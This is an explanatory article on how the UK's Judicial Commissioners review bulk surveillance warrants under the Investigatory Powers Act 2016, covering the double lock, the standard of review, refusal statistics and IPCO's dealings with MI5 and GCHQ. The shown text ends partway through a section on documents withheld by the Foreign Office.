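# How Judicial Commissioners Review Bulk Surveillance Warrants in the United Kingdom

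## The kinds of bulk warrant and the steps to approval

Under the United Kingdom's double lock, a minister's decision to issue certain surveillance warrants takes effect only after a judge has approved it. The minister is a Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary or the Foreign Secretary. The judge is a Judicial Commissioner, someone who holds or has held high judicial office and whom the Prime Minister has appointed to approve and oversee the use of covert powers. Parliament created the double lock in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (the 2016 Act), which covers interception, state hacking and data about communications. The double lock also applies to warrants against named suspects, but bulk warrants are harder to review because the file the judge receives need not name a suspect.

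An application for a targeted warrant describes a person, a group or a set of premises, so whoever decides on it can ask what evidence supports targeting them. Under a bulk warrant, an intelligence service gathers or keeps data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to it, because it does not yet know which few are. Analysts later search this data, often with a selector (a search term such as an email address or telephone number). They may select items for examination only if doing so serves an operational purpose that the warrant must name. These purposes come from a list that a Secretary of State has approved and the Prime Minister reviews each year.

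In practice, the list of purposes does little to distinguish one warrant from another. The agencies still rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supports the Commissioners and inspects the authorities that use the powers. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes in the 2024 warrants met the statutory test.

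### The four bulk powers

Only three bodies can apply for a bulk warrant: MI5, which works on threats inside the country; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6); and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

Bulk interception means collecting communications in transit or in storage on a network. GCHQ might, for example, copy the traffic on a fibre-optic cable between Britain and another continent, then search it for an email address that it links to a bomb-maker abroad. The main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, or data about those communications, but interception also collects messages between people within the islands. An analyst needs a separate, targeted examination warrant to select the content of messages by searching for someone known to be in the British Islands, but does not need one to select the data surrounding a message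 in this way.

Bulk equipment interference is large-scale hacking, again with an overseas focus. If a service believes that a terrorist cell is working in a foreign town but doesn't know its members' names, it could extract data from many phones and computers there and look for signs of the cell.

A bulk acquisition warrant requires a telephone or internet company to hand over communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. MI5 could, for example, obtain the call records of a whole network and search them for every number that had been in contact with an attacker's phone. Bulk acquisition has no overseas condition, so the records may be of calls between people in Britain.

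The fourth power concerns bulk personal datasets. Unlike the other warrants, this one lets a service keep and examine data but not obtain it. The 2016 Act defines such a dataset as information that includes personal data about a number of individuals, most of whom are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the service. A passport register would be one. A class warrant covers every dataset of a described kind, such as travel records, while a specific warrant covers one described dataset. A service cannot rely on a class warrant if the dataset includes health records, if a substantial part of it is other sensitive personal data, or if it raises novel or contentious questions. It must then seek approval from the minister and the judge for a specific warrant.

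### Where the double lock came from

Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, ministers alone signed interception warrants, including those for bulk interception, and retired judges checked a selection afterwards. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that GCHQ was intercepting communications on a scale the public had not known about.

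The reform was also timed to replace an emergency statute that was due to lapse at the end of 2016. Parliament had passed that statute in July 2014 in response to the European Court of Justice striking down the EU's directive on data retention, according to the Home Office's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). Three reviews, which made 198 recommendations between them, informed the replacement.

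David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote one of the three, *A Question of Trust* (2015). He wanted Judicial Commissioners to issue the warrants themselves. The government instead left the decision with ministers and required a Judicial Commissioner to approve it, so the double lock is a compromise between the old system and his proposal. While the Bill was before Parliament, Anderson also examined the operational case for the four bulk powers. His 2016 report found the case proven for three of them, and distinct but not yet proven for bulk equipment interference. The new procedure came into force in stages. In December 2018, IPCO announced in *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) that all warrants for the use of investigatory powers now needed a Commissioner's approval.

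### From application to renewal

The head of an intelligence service, or an official acting on the head's behalf, applies for the warrant. The applicant must argue that the warrant is necessary on a statutory ground, the main one being national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate. Under section 2 of the 2016 Act, the applicant, the minister and the Commissioner must each have regard to whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result, and to the public interest in privacy and in secure telecommunications.

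The Secretary of State then makes the decision personally and cannot delegate it to a junior minister. The 2016 Act states this expressly for dataset warrants, and the same rule applies to the other three powers. A senior official may sign a bulk equipment interference warrant or a specific dataset warrant if it is not practicable for the Secretary of State to sign it, but the Secretary of State must still have personally authorised it first. The Home Office described the requirement for a personal decision as a "pressure point", because routine warrants pile up during elections, parliamentary recesses and ministers' trips abroad. If a bulk interception warrant would require help from a telecommunications operator outside the United Kingdom, the Act requires the Secretary of State to consult the operator first and consider, among other things, the number of users affected, the cost and the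 technical feasibility.

The Commissioner then reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity, proportionality and the operational purposes. The legal test determines how searching this review must be. Commissioners can ask for more information before they decide, and IPCO's *Authorisations* says they do so whenever they feel that a point needs clarifying. The Secretary of State can issue the warrant only after the Commissioner approves it.

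A Commissioner who refuses must give the Secretary of State written reasons. The service can then revise its application and start again, or the Secretary of State can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide afresh on the same warrant. If the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses, or made the original refusal, the 2016 Act gives the Secretary of State no further appeal. There is no matching procedure for reviewing an approval, since the process is secret and its only party has no reason to challenge one. However, people who suspect that they have been under surveillance can complain to a separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

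For two kinds of bulk warrant the minister may act first and seek approval afterwards.

| Warrant | Can the minister issue it urgently, before approval? | Ordinary duration |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | No | 6 months |
| Bulk acquisition | No | 6 months |
| Bulk equipment interference | Yes | 6 months |
| Class dataset warrant | No | 12 months |
| Specific dataset warrant | Yes | 12 months |

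When a minister issues a warrant urgently, a Commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after issue. The warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it with a Commissioner's approval. (The official online text of Part 7 of the 2016 Act prints "12th" beside "fifth", but the longer limit was a temporary pandemic measure from 2020 and has lapsed.) If the Commissioner refuses approval, the warrant stops at once, and the Commissioner can order the service to destroy what it has collected. The minister cannot take the refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Bulk interception and bulk acquisition have no urgent route for a new warrant, but a minister can urgently add an operational purpose to an existing one, subject to a Commissioner's approval afterwards.

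Dataset warrants also lasted six months until Part 1 of the 2024 amending Act doubled the period to 12 months for any warrant issued or renewed after the change took effect. A Commissioner now reviews each dataset warrant once a year instead of twice.

To renew a bulk warrant, the Secretary of State must decide during its last 30 days that it is still necessary and proportionate, and a Commissioner must again approve the decision. The 2016 Act does not limit the number of renewals, so a warrant can run for many years if the Secretary of State and a Commissioner keep agreeing to renew it.

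### Who the Commissioners are

The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioners for renewable three-year terms. The Lord Chancellor, the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must jointly recommend each ordinary Commissioner. The Prime Minister can remove a Commissioner mid-term only with a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Many appointees join directly after serving as judges. IPCO's *Prime Minister appoints new Judicial Commissioner* (2026) noted, for example, that Sir James Goss, whose term began in February 2026, joined after retiring as a judge.

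Brian Leveson, a former President of the Queen's Bench Division, has been Investigatory Powers Commissioner since October 2019. His third term began in October 2025, according to the government's notice of the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner Reappointment*, and he has sat in the House of Lords as Lord Leveson since August 2026. Two of the Judicial Commissioners, Lord Hughes and Sir Peter Gross, became his deputies in July 2026 and can act in his absence, according to IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026). The Home Office had proposed in 2023 that deputies be able to act for an absent Commissioner, including in making fresh decisions after a refusal.

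Commissioners work part time. In October 2024 their number fell from 15 to 13, and each one's commitment fell from 90 days a year to 80, which cut the total by 23%, from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO maintains that the service for authorisations has not suffered. This is plausible for warrants, since the number of applications stayed roughly level between 2022 and 2024. But IPCO has also taken on several new duties since 2017 without extra money for them.

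The Home Office funds the Commissioners' work. The 2016 Act requires the Secretary of State to consult the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and then provide the staff and facilities that the Secretary of State "considers necessary". The Treasury must approve staff numbers. For 2025/26 the Home Secretary allocated £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. The arrangement is awkward because the Home Secretary is also one of the ministers whose warrants the Commissioners review, though nothing IPCO has published suggests that a minister has used the budget to influence a decision. In July 2025 IPCO warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions on police requests for communications data. Neither would directly affect the approval of bulk warrants, but inspections are one of the main ways Commissioners learn what a service did with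 a warrant after they approved it.

### The dataset regimes added in 2024

Before 2024, a collection of newspaper articles went through the same warrant procedure as a file on airline passengers if both held personal data on people of no intelligence interest. The Home Office wanted a lighter regime for the less private material. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed the idea, provided that datasets, or classes of them, entered that regime only with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Parliament legislated the following year through the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, which added two new Parts to the 2016 Act.

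Part 7A covers datasets in which the people concerned could have no reasonable expectation of privacy, or only a low one. Relevant factors include whether they made the data public themselves and how widely known it already is. The head of the intelligence service, or someone acting for the head, grants the authorisation, which lasts 12 months. No Secretary of State takes the decision, so this is not a double lock. An individual authorisation covers one dataset, while a category authorisation covers a kind of dataset. A Commissioner must approve every category authorisation in advance. An individual authorisation also needs prior approval, unless the case is urgent or the dataset falls within a category that a Commissioner has already approved. The broader an approved category is, the more datasets the service can add without returning to a Commissioner.

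Shortly before the regime began, the agencies showed IPCO some draft category applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they defined the categories. It also discussed at length whether the intended use of a dataset should affect its classification. The government's draft code of practice suggested that it might, for instance where a service wants data to build and test machine learning models. IPCO agreed that use is relevant, but not that this use points towards low privacy. It thought the opposite might be true, depending on what the model is for.

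Part 7B covers datasets that someone else holds, such as a company's customer records, and that an intelligence service searches in place instead of copying. The full double lock applies, so the Secretary of State decides whether to issue the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. The warrant lasts 12 months, and there is an urgent route like the one for specific dataset warrants. IPCO expected the requirement to begin in April 2025, and the government published the statutory code, *Intelligence services’ use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025), that June.

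These warrants are unusually hard to assess. A service often has limited knowledge of what is in a dataset held by another body, so the Commissioner may have to judge whether a search is proportionate without knowing how much personal information it covers. IPCO also accepts that in many cases auditing the service's access afterwards may be technically impossible, or unwise because the service does not want to leave an outside body with a record of the people it has searched for.

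## The test a Judicial Commissioner applies

A Judicial Commissioner reviews a decision that the Secretary of State has already made. For bulk interception, section 140 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lists the conclusions under review. The minister must have concluded that:

- the warrant is necessary on a ground that the Act allows;
- the conduct it would authorise is proportionate to what the service wants to achieve;
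- examining the material "is or may be necessary" for each operational purpose in the warrant, and doing so serves a ground on which the warrant rests.

If the warrant would require help from an operator outside the United Kingdom, the Commissioner also reviews the matters the minister had to consider after consulting that operator.

Section 140 also requires the Commissioner to apply the principles that a court would apply in judicial review, the procedure by which judges test whether a public decision is lawful. The Commissioner must review the decision carefully enough to comply with the privacy duties in section 2. One of these is to consider whether information, such as a lawyer's advice or the identity of a journalist's source, deserves more protection because it is especially sensitive. But section 2 makes the duties subject to other relevant considerations, including national security,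 so the Commissioner must consider privacy but need not put it first.

Before issuing a warrant, the minister must be satisfied that the service has proper arrangements for storing, sharing and destroying what it collects. Section 140 does not require the Commissioner to review that conclusion. Poor arrangements can still count against a warrant because they make the intrusion worse, which affects whether the warrant is proportionate.

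Sections 159 and 179 apply the same test to bulk acquisition and bulk equipment interference, without the item on overseas operators. Section 208, on dataset warrants, also omits that item. The permitted grounds for a dataset warrant are wider and include serious crime alone. The other bulk warrants must be based on national security, though they may add serious crime or economic interests that bear on national security.

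### Necessity and proportionality

Necessity means that a warrant must be needed for a ground set out in statute. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that a necessary measure need not be indispensable but must be more than useful or desirable. A service must therefore show a real need for the intelligence.

Proportionality requires that the intrusion be justified by what the service expects to achieve and be no greater than needed. It differs from necessity most clearly when a service has a good reason to act but asks for too much. For example, intelligence on a foreign state's assassins may well be necessary for national security, but copying the traffic on ten cables would be disproportionate if two of them carried nearly all the relevant messages. An unnecessary warrant cannot be proportionate, because there is no need that could justify the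 intrusion.

Bulk powers make this balance unusually hard to judge. Most of the people affected are not suspects, and no analyst will read most of their messages. The Commissioner has to weigh a slight intrusion into many people's privacy and a serious intrusion into a few people's against a benefit that may come from a handful of messages.

### How closely the Commissioner looks

Judges apply different degrees of scrutiny in different judicial reviews. Under the most lenient standard, called the Wednesbury test after a 1947 case, a judge asks only whether the decision was irrational, meaning that no reasonable authority could have reached it. A minister's decision can therefore stand even if the minister weighed the evidence badly, as long as they did not weigh it absurdly.

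When a decision interferes with a human right, a court decides for itself whether the interference is proportionate. It gives weight to the minister's view, especially where the minister knows more than the judge, but it can find a decision disproportionate even if a reasonable person might have made it.

Deciding afresh goes further still, because the judge takes the minister's place and can refuse a warrant simply because a more cautious policy seems wiser to them. Anderson's 2015 proposal that Judicial Commissioners issue the warrants themselves would have given them this role.

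The Commissioners chose proportionality review, an approach IPCO set out in Advisory Notice 1/2018 in March 2018, under Sir Adrian Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*, IPCO rejected the Wednesbury test. Commissioners would instead ask whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The UK Supreme Court had used essentially the same four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013).

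Commissioners still review the minister's decision rather than make it afresh. They would allow the minister "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether a warrant serves foreign policy or national security aims. The notice does not bind them. IPCO (2018) described it as a guide, which it expected to amend with experience.

Anderson still welcomed it. He told Computer Weekly that IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn", and that the new Commissioner was doing his job if the authorities felt a little uncomfortable. Graham Smith, an internet lawyer, also expected greater scrutiny than the Wednesbury test would have allowed.

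### Whether the minister still decides

The notice addressed a complaint first made before the Act was passed. When the government published its draft Bill in November 2015, the Conservative MP David Davis objected that a judge would check whether the minister had followed the correct procedure, but not the evidence. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice who was then Chief Surveillance Commissioner, told the parliamentary committee examining the draft that "judicial review" meant different things to different people, and that Parliament should define it. Keir Starmer, who led for Labour in the Commons committee on the Bill, wanted Commissioners to decide for themselves whether a warrant was necessary and proportionate.

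Critics argue that a minister who follows the procedure and gives plausible reasons will get the warrant, so the minister still makes the real decision, as before 2016. They start from the wording of the test, which has the Commissioner review the minister's conclusions rather than form new ones. The standard is judicial review, in which a court asks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. The Commissioner hears from only one side, and courts defer to ministers on national security because ministers have access to the intelligence and answer to Parliament, a view the House of Lords took in *Rehman* (2001), a deportation case.

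Defenders of the Bill disputed the claim about judicial review. Lord Pannick, a barrister and crossbench peer, argued in *The Times* that judicial review was flexible enough to allow close scrutiny. He pointed to control orders, the restrictions that a Home Secretary could once place on terrorism suspects. The statute on control orders also required judges to apply judicial review principles, yet the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that they must scrutinise intensely whether each restriction was necessary.

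The Human Rights Act 1998 supports the same reading. Under the Act, a minister who breaches the right to private life acts unlawfully. Bulk interception interferes with that right, and the interference is a breach unless it is proportionate. Even a judge who asks only whether the minister acted lawfully must therefore decide whether the warrant is proportionate, which is a question of substance.

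In June 2016, after Labour had pressed for a stricter test, the Commons partly met the critics' demands. It added the requirement that Commissioners take enough care to comply with their privacy duties, but kept the reference to judicial review.

IPCO has also tried to compensate for having nobody argue against the warrant. Computer Weekly reported that, under the notice, the authorities must disclose anything that might undermine their case, including credible evidence that a target is not legitimate, and must point out where the law is unclear or their reading of it is novel. Commissioners can take advice from an independent barrister, and inspectors can tell them about past failings. Anderson thought that some cases might involve argument between that barrister and the agency, making the process closer to the contested hearings held for certain warrants in the United States and Canada.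 He considered this particularly important for the more contentious bulk warrants. However, IPCO said in the notice that it expected most applications to be routine or renewals, which would need less detail and less consideration.

The defenders have the stronger argument about procedure, because a Commissioner who follows the notice does examine the substance. Their reply is much weaker on deference. A Commissioner will seldom have grounds to disagree if the Foreign Secretary concludes that a group abroad threatens Britain, and a graver threat can justify more intrusion. Commissioners are better placed to question the means, such as whether a narrower warrant would be enough or whether the last one produced what the service had promised.

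### Operational purposes

Operational purposes ought to help with those questions, because they state what analysts may look for. The heads of the intelligence services keep the list of purposes. A Secretary of State can approve an entry only if it is more detailed than the statutory grounds, so "national security" alone would not qualify. Every three months a Secretary of State must give a copy of the list to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that oversees the agencies. The Prime Minister carried out the 2024 review of the list in September. Judicial Commissioners do not approve the list, but they see the purposes that a warrant names.

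The agencies name every purpose on the list in most bulk warrants. The Act expressly allows this, but the practice leaves the Commissioner with little information on which to base a decision. Broad purposes also make it easier for an analyst to justify a search later.

IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the list could be more specific for bulk interception. It noted that no one had ever applied to modify an operational purpose. It suggested that some descriptions may be too general, so that new work always fits under an old heading, or that the agencies may need that breadth to respond quickly to emerging crises.

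These explanations are compatible, since a description broad enough to cover an unforeseen crisis will rarely need changing. Ministers can already add a purpose to an existing warrant urgently, which weakens the argument from speed. That argument would be stronger if adding a new purpose to the list took a long time. IPCO planned to use its next bulk interception inspection to test whether modification was feasible, and promised to publish its conclusions in its report for 2025, which came out in October 2026.

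Even a more specific operational purpose would describe only why an analyst may search, not which selectors the analyst will use. The European Court of Human Rights has separate requirements for selectors.

### An invented example: renewing a bulk interception warrant

Suppose GCHQ applies to renew a warrant, first issued 18 months ago, to copy the traffic on a cable between Cornwall and North Africa. GCHQ is following a militant group that it believes is planning to attack British tourists. The Foreign Secretary has decided to renew the warrant, and the file goes to a Judicial Commissioner. The case and its figures are invented.

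When reviewing necessity, the Commissioner would probably accept a threat assessment that recent intelligence supports, even if the Commissioner thought it too pessimistic. But if the application repeated last year's assessment while a newer report in the same file described the group as disbanded, the Commissioner could refuse approval, because the wide margin of judgment given to ministers does not cover conclusions without evidence.

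To assess proportionality, the Commissioner looks at what the interception has produced. Over the past six months analysts opened 4,000 messages and wrote 25 intelligence reports, nine of them about the group. That is few reports from billions of copied messages, though it may be enough if one of them exposed a planned bombing. A more serious problem for GCHQ is that it now knows the telephone numbers of the group's 11 members, so targeted interception of those numbers might achieve the same result. GCHQ could answer that the members change phones every week and that only the bulk traffic reveals the new numbers. Without such an answer, the Commissioner would have a strong reason to refuse the warrant.

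The Commissioner might also ask how reliable GCHQ's methods are. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that IPCO's report for 2025 disclosed a flawed method of finding new suspects, which had led GCHQ to link innocent people to terrorism. On five occasions, officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports and downloaded the contents of their devices. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. But once such a fault is known, the Commissioner should weigh it at the next renewal, because it adds to the harm and reduces the expected benefit.

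The invented warrant names every operational purpose on the list, including one about cyber attacks from a region whose traffic does not use this cable. "May be necessary" is a low standard, which GCHQ could meet by showing a realistic chance of finding relevant messages. If GCHQ could not show that, the Commissioner should not approve the warrant with that purpose in it, but GCHQ could remove the purpose and apply again.

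The cable carries calls between asylum seekers and their British solicitors, so under the privacy duties the Commissioner must also consider whether these calls need extra protection. The Commissioner could refuse an application that ignored this issue, particularly if GCHQ had come across such calls before.

A decision can also fail on ordinary judicial review grounds. For example, officials might give the Foreign Secretary a summary that leaves out an inspector's finding of unjustified searches. The Commissioner could then refuse approval because the minister decided without relevant information, even if a fully informed minister might properly have renewed the warrant. In most such cases, though, a Commissioner would probably ask for an explanation before refusing.

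### Datasets for building machine learning models

Under Part 7A, the lighter regime for less private datasets, the question is instead how much privacy the people in a dataset could reasonably expect. IPCO and the government agree that an agency's plan to build a machine learning model can affect the answer, but IPCO does not accept that such a plan necessarily supports a finding that the expectation is low.

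There is a case for considering how the data will be used. Engineers can train a translation model on foreign news articles without anyone reading about a particular person or taking action against anyone. The statutory factors mostly concern the data itself and how public it already is, but the Act requires regard to all the circumstances, which could include the data's use.

Two examples show why IPCO was cautious about whether an agency's intended use of data raises or lowers the expectation of privacy. An agency might use the same collection of public holiday photographs to train a model that tells lorries from tanks or one that recognises faces. People who post a picture for anyone to see may still reasonably expect that an intelligence service will not use it to identify them elsewhere.

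If the intended use of a dataset matters, however, the same dataset can qualify for one project and not for another. This is a problem for category authorisations, because a category defined only by data type, such as "published photographs", would cover both projects. IPCO said that any category application in this area must satisfy a Commissioner that it has appropriate parameters. These would probably have to limit what the agency may build as well as what data it may use.

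In 2024 IPCO also defined which uses of AI concern it, and its inspectors now use a framework to identify cases within its oversight. The framework may help IPCO find out what models the agencies are building, but a Commissioner must still judge how much privacy the people in a dataset could reasonably expect.

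## How often bulk warrants are refused, and what that shows

Judicial Commissioners rarely refuse a bulk warrant. In 2024 they considered 239 and refused one, or about 0.4%. In 2022 they approved all 258, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*. The figures below count new warrants and renewals together.

| Year | Bulk interception | Bulk equipment interference | Bulk acquisition | Class dataset | Specific dataset | Total approved | Considered | Refused |
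|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 10 | 18 | 101 | 85 | 244 | – | – |
| 2020 | 31 | 12 | 14 | 108 | 76 | 241 | – | – |
| 2021 | 33 | 13 | 14 | 111 | 66 | 237 | – | – |
| 2022 | 30 | 16 | 24 | 111 | 77 | 258 | 258 | 0 |
| 2023 | 26 | 23 | 21 | 114 | 83 | 267 | – | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 29 | 24 | 89 | 69 | 238 | 239 | 1 (class dataset) |

The rows with dashes come from an IPCO chart that covers only approvals. The chart lists 98 class dataset approvals in 2024, but IPCO's detailed breakdown for that year lists 89 approvals out of 90 applications. The table uses 89, which fits with the one refusal; 98 is probably 89 with the digits swapped. A newer annual report, covering 2025, came out on 29 October 2026.

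The 2018 figures are not comparable, because ministers were still issuing some warrants without a judge's approval until that December, when the double lock began to cover every kind of warrant.

The table includes renewals, so it overstates the number of separate operations. A bulk interception warrant that runs all year needs approval about twice, so the 27 approvals in 2024 may represent about 14 warrants. Dataset warrants now last a full year, so the number of approvals for them should fall after 2024 even if the agencies keep the same datasets.

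The clearest change is in approvals for bulk equipment interference, or large-scale hacking, which almost tripled between 2019 and 2024. Approvals for bulk interception fell slightly over the same period. In 2016, Anderson found that the case for bulk equipment interference was not yet proven. Commissioners refused no applications to use this power in 2022 or 2024.

Commissioners also control some of what analysts do with bulk material once a service has it. In 2024 they approved all 209 applications for targeted examination warrants, which cover searches for people in the British Islands. They also gave 23 approvals for searches meant, or highly likely, to turn up journalists' confidential material or sources. The law first required those approvals that year.

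### Bulk and targeted warrants compared

In 2024 Commissioners refused one of 3,059 applications for targeted interception (0.03%) and eight of 3,036 for targeted equipment interference (0.26%). The bulk rate is higher than both, but it reflects only one refusal, of a dataset warrant, so it is weak evidence that Commissioners are stricter with bulk powers.

The zeros in the other columns are also weak evidence, because there were so few decisions. If every application for bulk interception had a one in twenty chance of refusal, there would still be a 25% chance of seeing no refusals in 27 decisions (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). For the 57 decisions in 2022 and 2024 combined, that chance falls to about 5%. The true refusal rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 5%, but there are too few decisions to tell whether it is 3% or 0.1%. Renewals weaken the evidence further, because the Commissioner often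 sees much the same file that a colleague approved six months earlier.

### Queries, revisions and withdrawals

Commissioners query applications more often than they refuse them. In 2024 they sought outside clarification in 93 cases across all powers and refused 13 applications. In most of the 93 cases the applicant supplied enough information, or revised the application, and the Commissioner then approved it. If a service dropped two cables from a bulk interception warrant because a Commissioner had asked why it needed them, the warrant would still appear in the statistics as an ordinary approval.

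Withdrawn applications do not count as refusals. In 2022, Commissioners sought clarification 88 times. Twelve applications that year were withdrawn or needed no decision, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) attributed seven of the withdrawals to Commissioners' enquiries. Commissioners formally refused only six applications, so including the seven withdrawals would more than double the number that failed under scrutiny.

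IPCO does not break down the queries or withdrawals by power, so it is possible that none of them concerned a bulk warrant. The law does not require this breakdown. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the annual report to include the numbers of warrants considered and approved, from which readers can calculate the refusals, but it does not mention queries.

Commissioners intervene in few cases, even when queries are counted. They considered more than 7,000 applications in 2024 and queried a little over 1% of them. The IPCO staff who decide on requests for communications data, mostly from the police, intervene more often. In 2024 they sent back 29,129 requests for more work, about 9% of their decisions, but rejected only 65 outright. Reviewers can therefore intervene often while rejecting very few requests, and IPCO cites the number of returned requests as evidence of its scrutiny.

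By that measure the Commissioners look less demanding than IPCO's staff. Some of the gap may arise because officials and a Secretary of State have already vetted a bulk warrant before a Commissioner sees it, while a police request for call records gets much less vetting before it reaches IPCO's staff.

### Careful applications or deferential judges

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) described the small number of refusals in 2023 as "indicative of the careful scrutiny public authorities take in preparing applications" and of the Commissioners' rigorous approach.

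The first half of this is plausible. Weak applications may never reach a judge, and the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2021* found that the Home Office was providing robust quality control. The agencies also renew the same warrants repeatedly, which gives them many chances to learn what Commissioners will accept.

The second half does not follow. If the quality of applications stays the same, a more rigorous judge will refuse more of them. Rigour can lower the refusal rate only by deterring weak applications, and the evidence of that would be the applications the agencies dropped or rewrote.

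Critics who thought judicial review too weak a test would say the refusal rate is low because Commissioners defer to ministers, and one comparison in IPCO's figures supports them. An agency that wants to keep material covered by legal professional privilege, such as a suspect's conversation with a lawyer, must ask a Commissioner for permission, and there is no ministerial decision to defer to. Commissioners refused three of 144 such requests in 2024 and two of 102 in 2022, about 2% in each year, which is roughly five times the refusal rate for bulk warrants in 2024.

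Deference to ministers could explain this gap, but so could the difference in subject matter. Keeping privileged material is always contentious, whereas many bulk applications are routine renewals. Judges also know far more about legal privilege than about tracking terrorist groups abroad, so they may feel more confident ruling on privilege.

IPCO also appears willing to confront the agencies. In 2023 its inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements for companies to hand over data voluntarily, and GCHQ turned out to read the rules the same way. Under a code of practice, agencies should not invite telephone and internet companies to disclose communications data by relying on exemptions from data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that the companies needed no exemption, because the statutes allowing such disclosures were enough to inform customers about them. Leveson rejected this as "wholly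 unrealistic", since few customers would understand the legislation, and concluded that both agencies had made an error that fell within IPCO's remit.

He did, however, accept that following the rule strictly would be unworkable, and the government left it out of the new code in June 2025. The dispute was also about the meaning of a legal text, a question on which judges have the least reason to defer. The same judge might correct an agency's reading of a code and still accept the Foreign Secretary's view of a threat.

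IPCO could help to settle the matter by publishing its reasons for querying bulk warrant applications and the number that agencies then narrowed or withdrew. It already publishes its reasons for returning requests for communications data. In 2024, 18% of those reasons concerned necessity and 12% proportionality. Similar figures for bulk warrants would show whether Commissioners challenge the substance of applications. Frequent substantive changes would be evidence against deference. Few changes would fit either explanation, since good applications and deferential Commissioners both lead to quick approvals.

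A stronger test would be to remove the minister's conclusions from a sample of approved files and ask a second Commissioner to decide them afresh. If the second Commissioner approved nearly all of them, that would suggest refusals are rare because the agencies' applications are good, whereas many refusals would suggest that Commissioners defer to the minister. IPCO could publish the totals without revealing anything about the warrants.

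### The MI5 data-handling case

A second judge working from the same file would still miss anything the agency had left out of it. This happened with MI5, which told IPCO in February 2019 that it could not be confident of complying with the law in one of the computer systems where it stored and analysed material obtained under warrants.

The 2016 Act requires a service to limit copying and access to the minimum necessary, and to destroy material once there is no lawful reason to keep it. MI5 did not have adequate control over what was in the system, or over when staff reviewed and deleted it. Senior people had known about the risk for years.

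IPCO inspected the system in March. Sir Adrian Fulford, Leveson's predecessor, gave his decision on 5 April 2019. He found that MI5 had held and handled data in a way that was "undoubtedly unlawful". He also concluded that MI5's assurances to the Commissioners about its safeguards could not be reconciled with what it had known. Commissioners had relied on those assurances when approving warrants.

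Fulford nevertheless allowed approvals to continue, because he accepted that MI5's new precautions would let it handle fresh material lawfully. He said MI5 was, in effect, in "special measures", meaning that IPCO would inspect it again and would need more persuading than usual that it was complying. The fault lay in a system that served many investigations, so refusing every application that depended on it could have halted urgent counter-terrorism work.

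The Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament about the problem in general terms on 9 May 2019. The details came out in June through a High Court challenge to the 2016 Act by Liberty, a civil liberties group. Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, then brought a claim against MI5 and the Home Secretary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

The Tribunal gave judgment on 30 January 2023. It found that MI5 had serious failings from late 2014 and had held data unlawfully because it lacked proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting that data. It also ruled against the Home Office because, between 2016 and 2019, Home Secretaries had issued warrants to MI5 without making adequate enquiries about its compliance, despite warning signs. The Tribunal declined to quash the warrants.

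For much of this period there was no double lock, so ministers alone approved the warrants. The Commissioners began reviewing MI5's applications in 2018, but they did not discover the problem either. Like the ministers, they relied on MI5's own account of its safeguards, so they had little chance of noticing that it was wrong. The refusal rate for those months could not have revealed the failure, because approvals based on false assurances are counted like any others.

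MI5 eventually reported the problem itself, and IPCO still learns of many mistakes from the agencies' own reports. In 2022 the three intelligence agencies reported 238 errors, up from 158 the year before. IPCO found that a substantial number concerned activity before 2022, because the agencies had built up a backlog during the pandemic. If a warrant came up for renewal before the agency reported an error made under it, the Commissioner may not have known about the error.

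A more recent case raises further doubts about MI5's reliability as a source. Sir John Goldring, then Leveson's deputy, investigated how the High Court and the Tribunal were given false evidence in proceedings about an MI5 informant known as Agent X. He found serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The case did not concern a bulk warrant, but the Tribunal also hears complaints about bulk surveillance.

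### Withheld documents and missing devices

During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO noticed that certain applications to the Foreign Secretary referred to documents IPCO had not seen. It asked for them, and the Foreign Office refused. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary confirmed the refusal, saying the documents were outside IPCO's remit. The department offered a summary of his conclusions in place of the documents.

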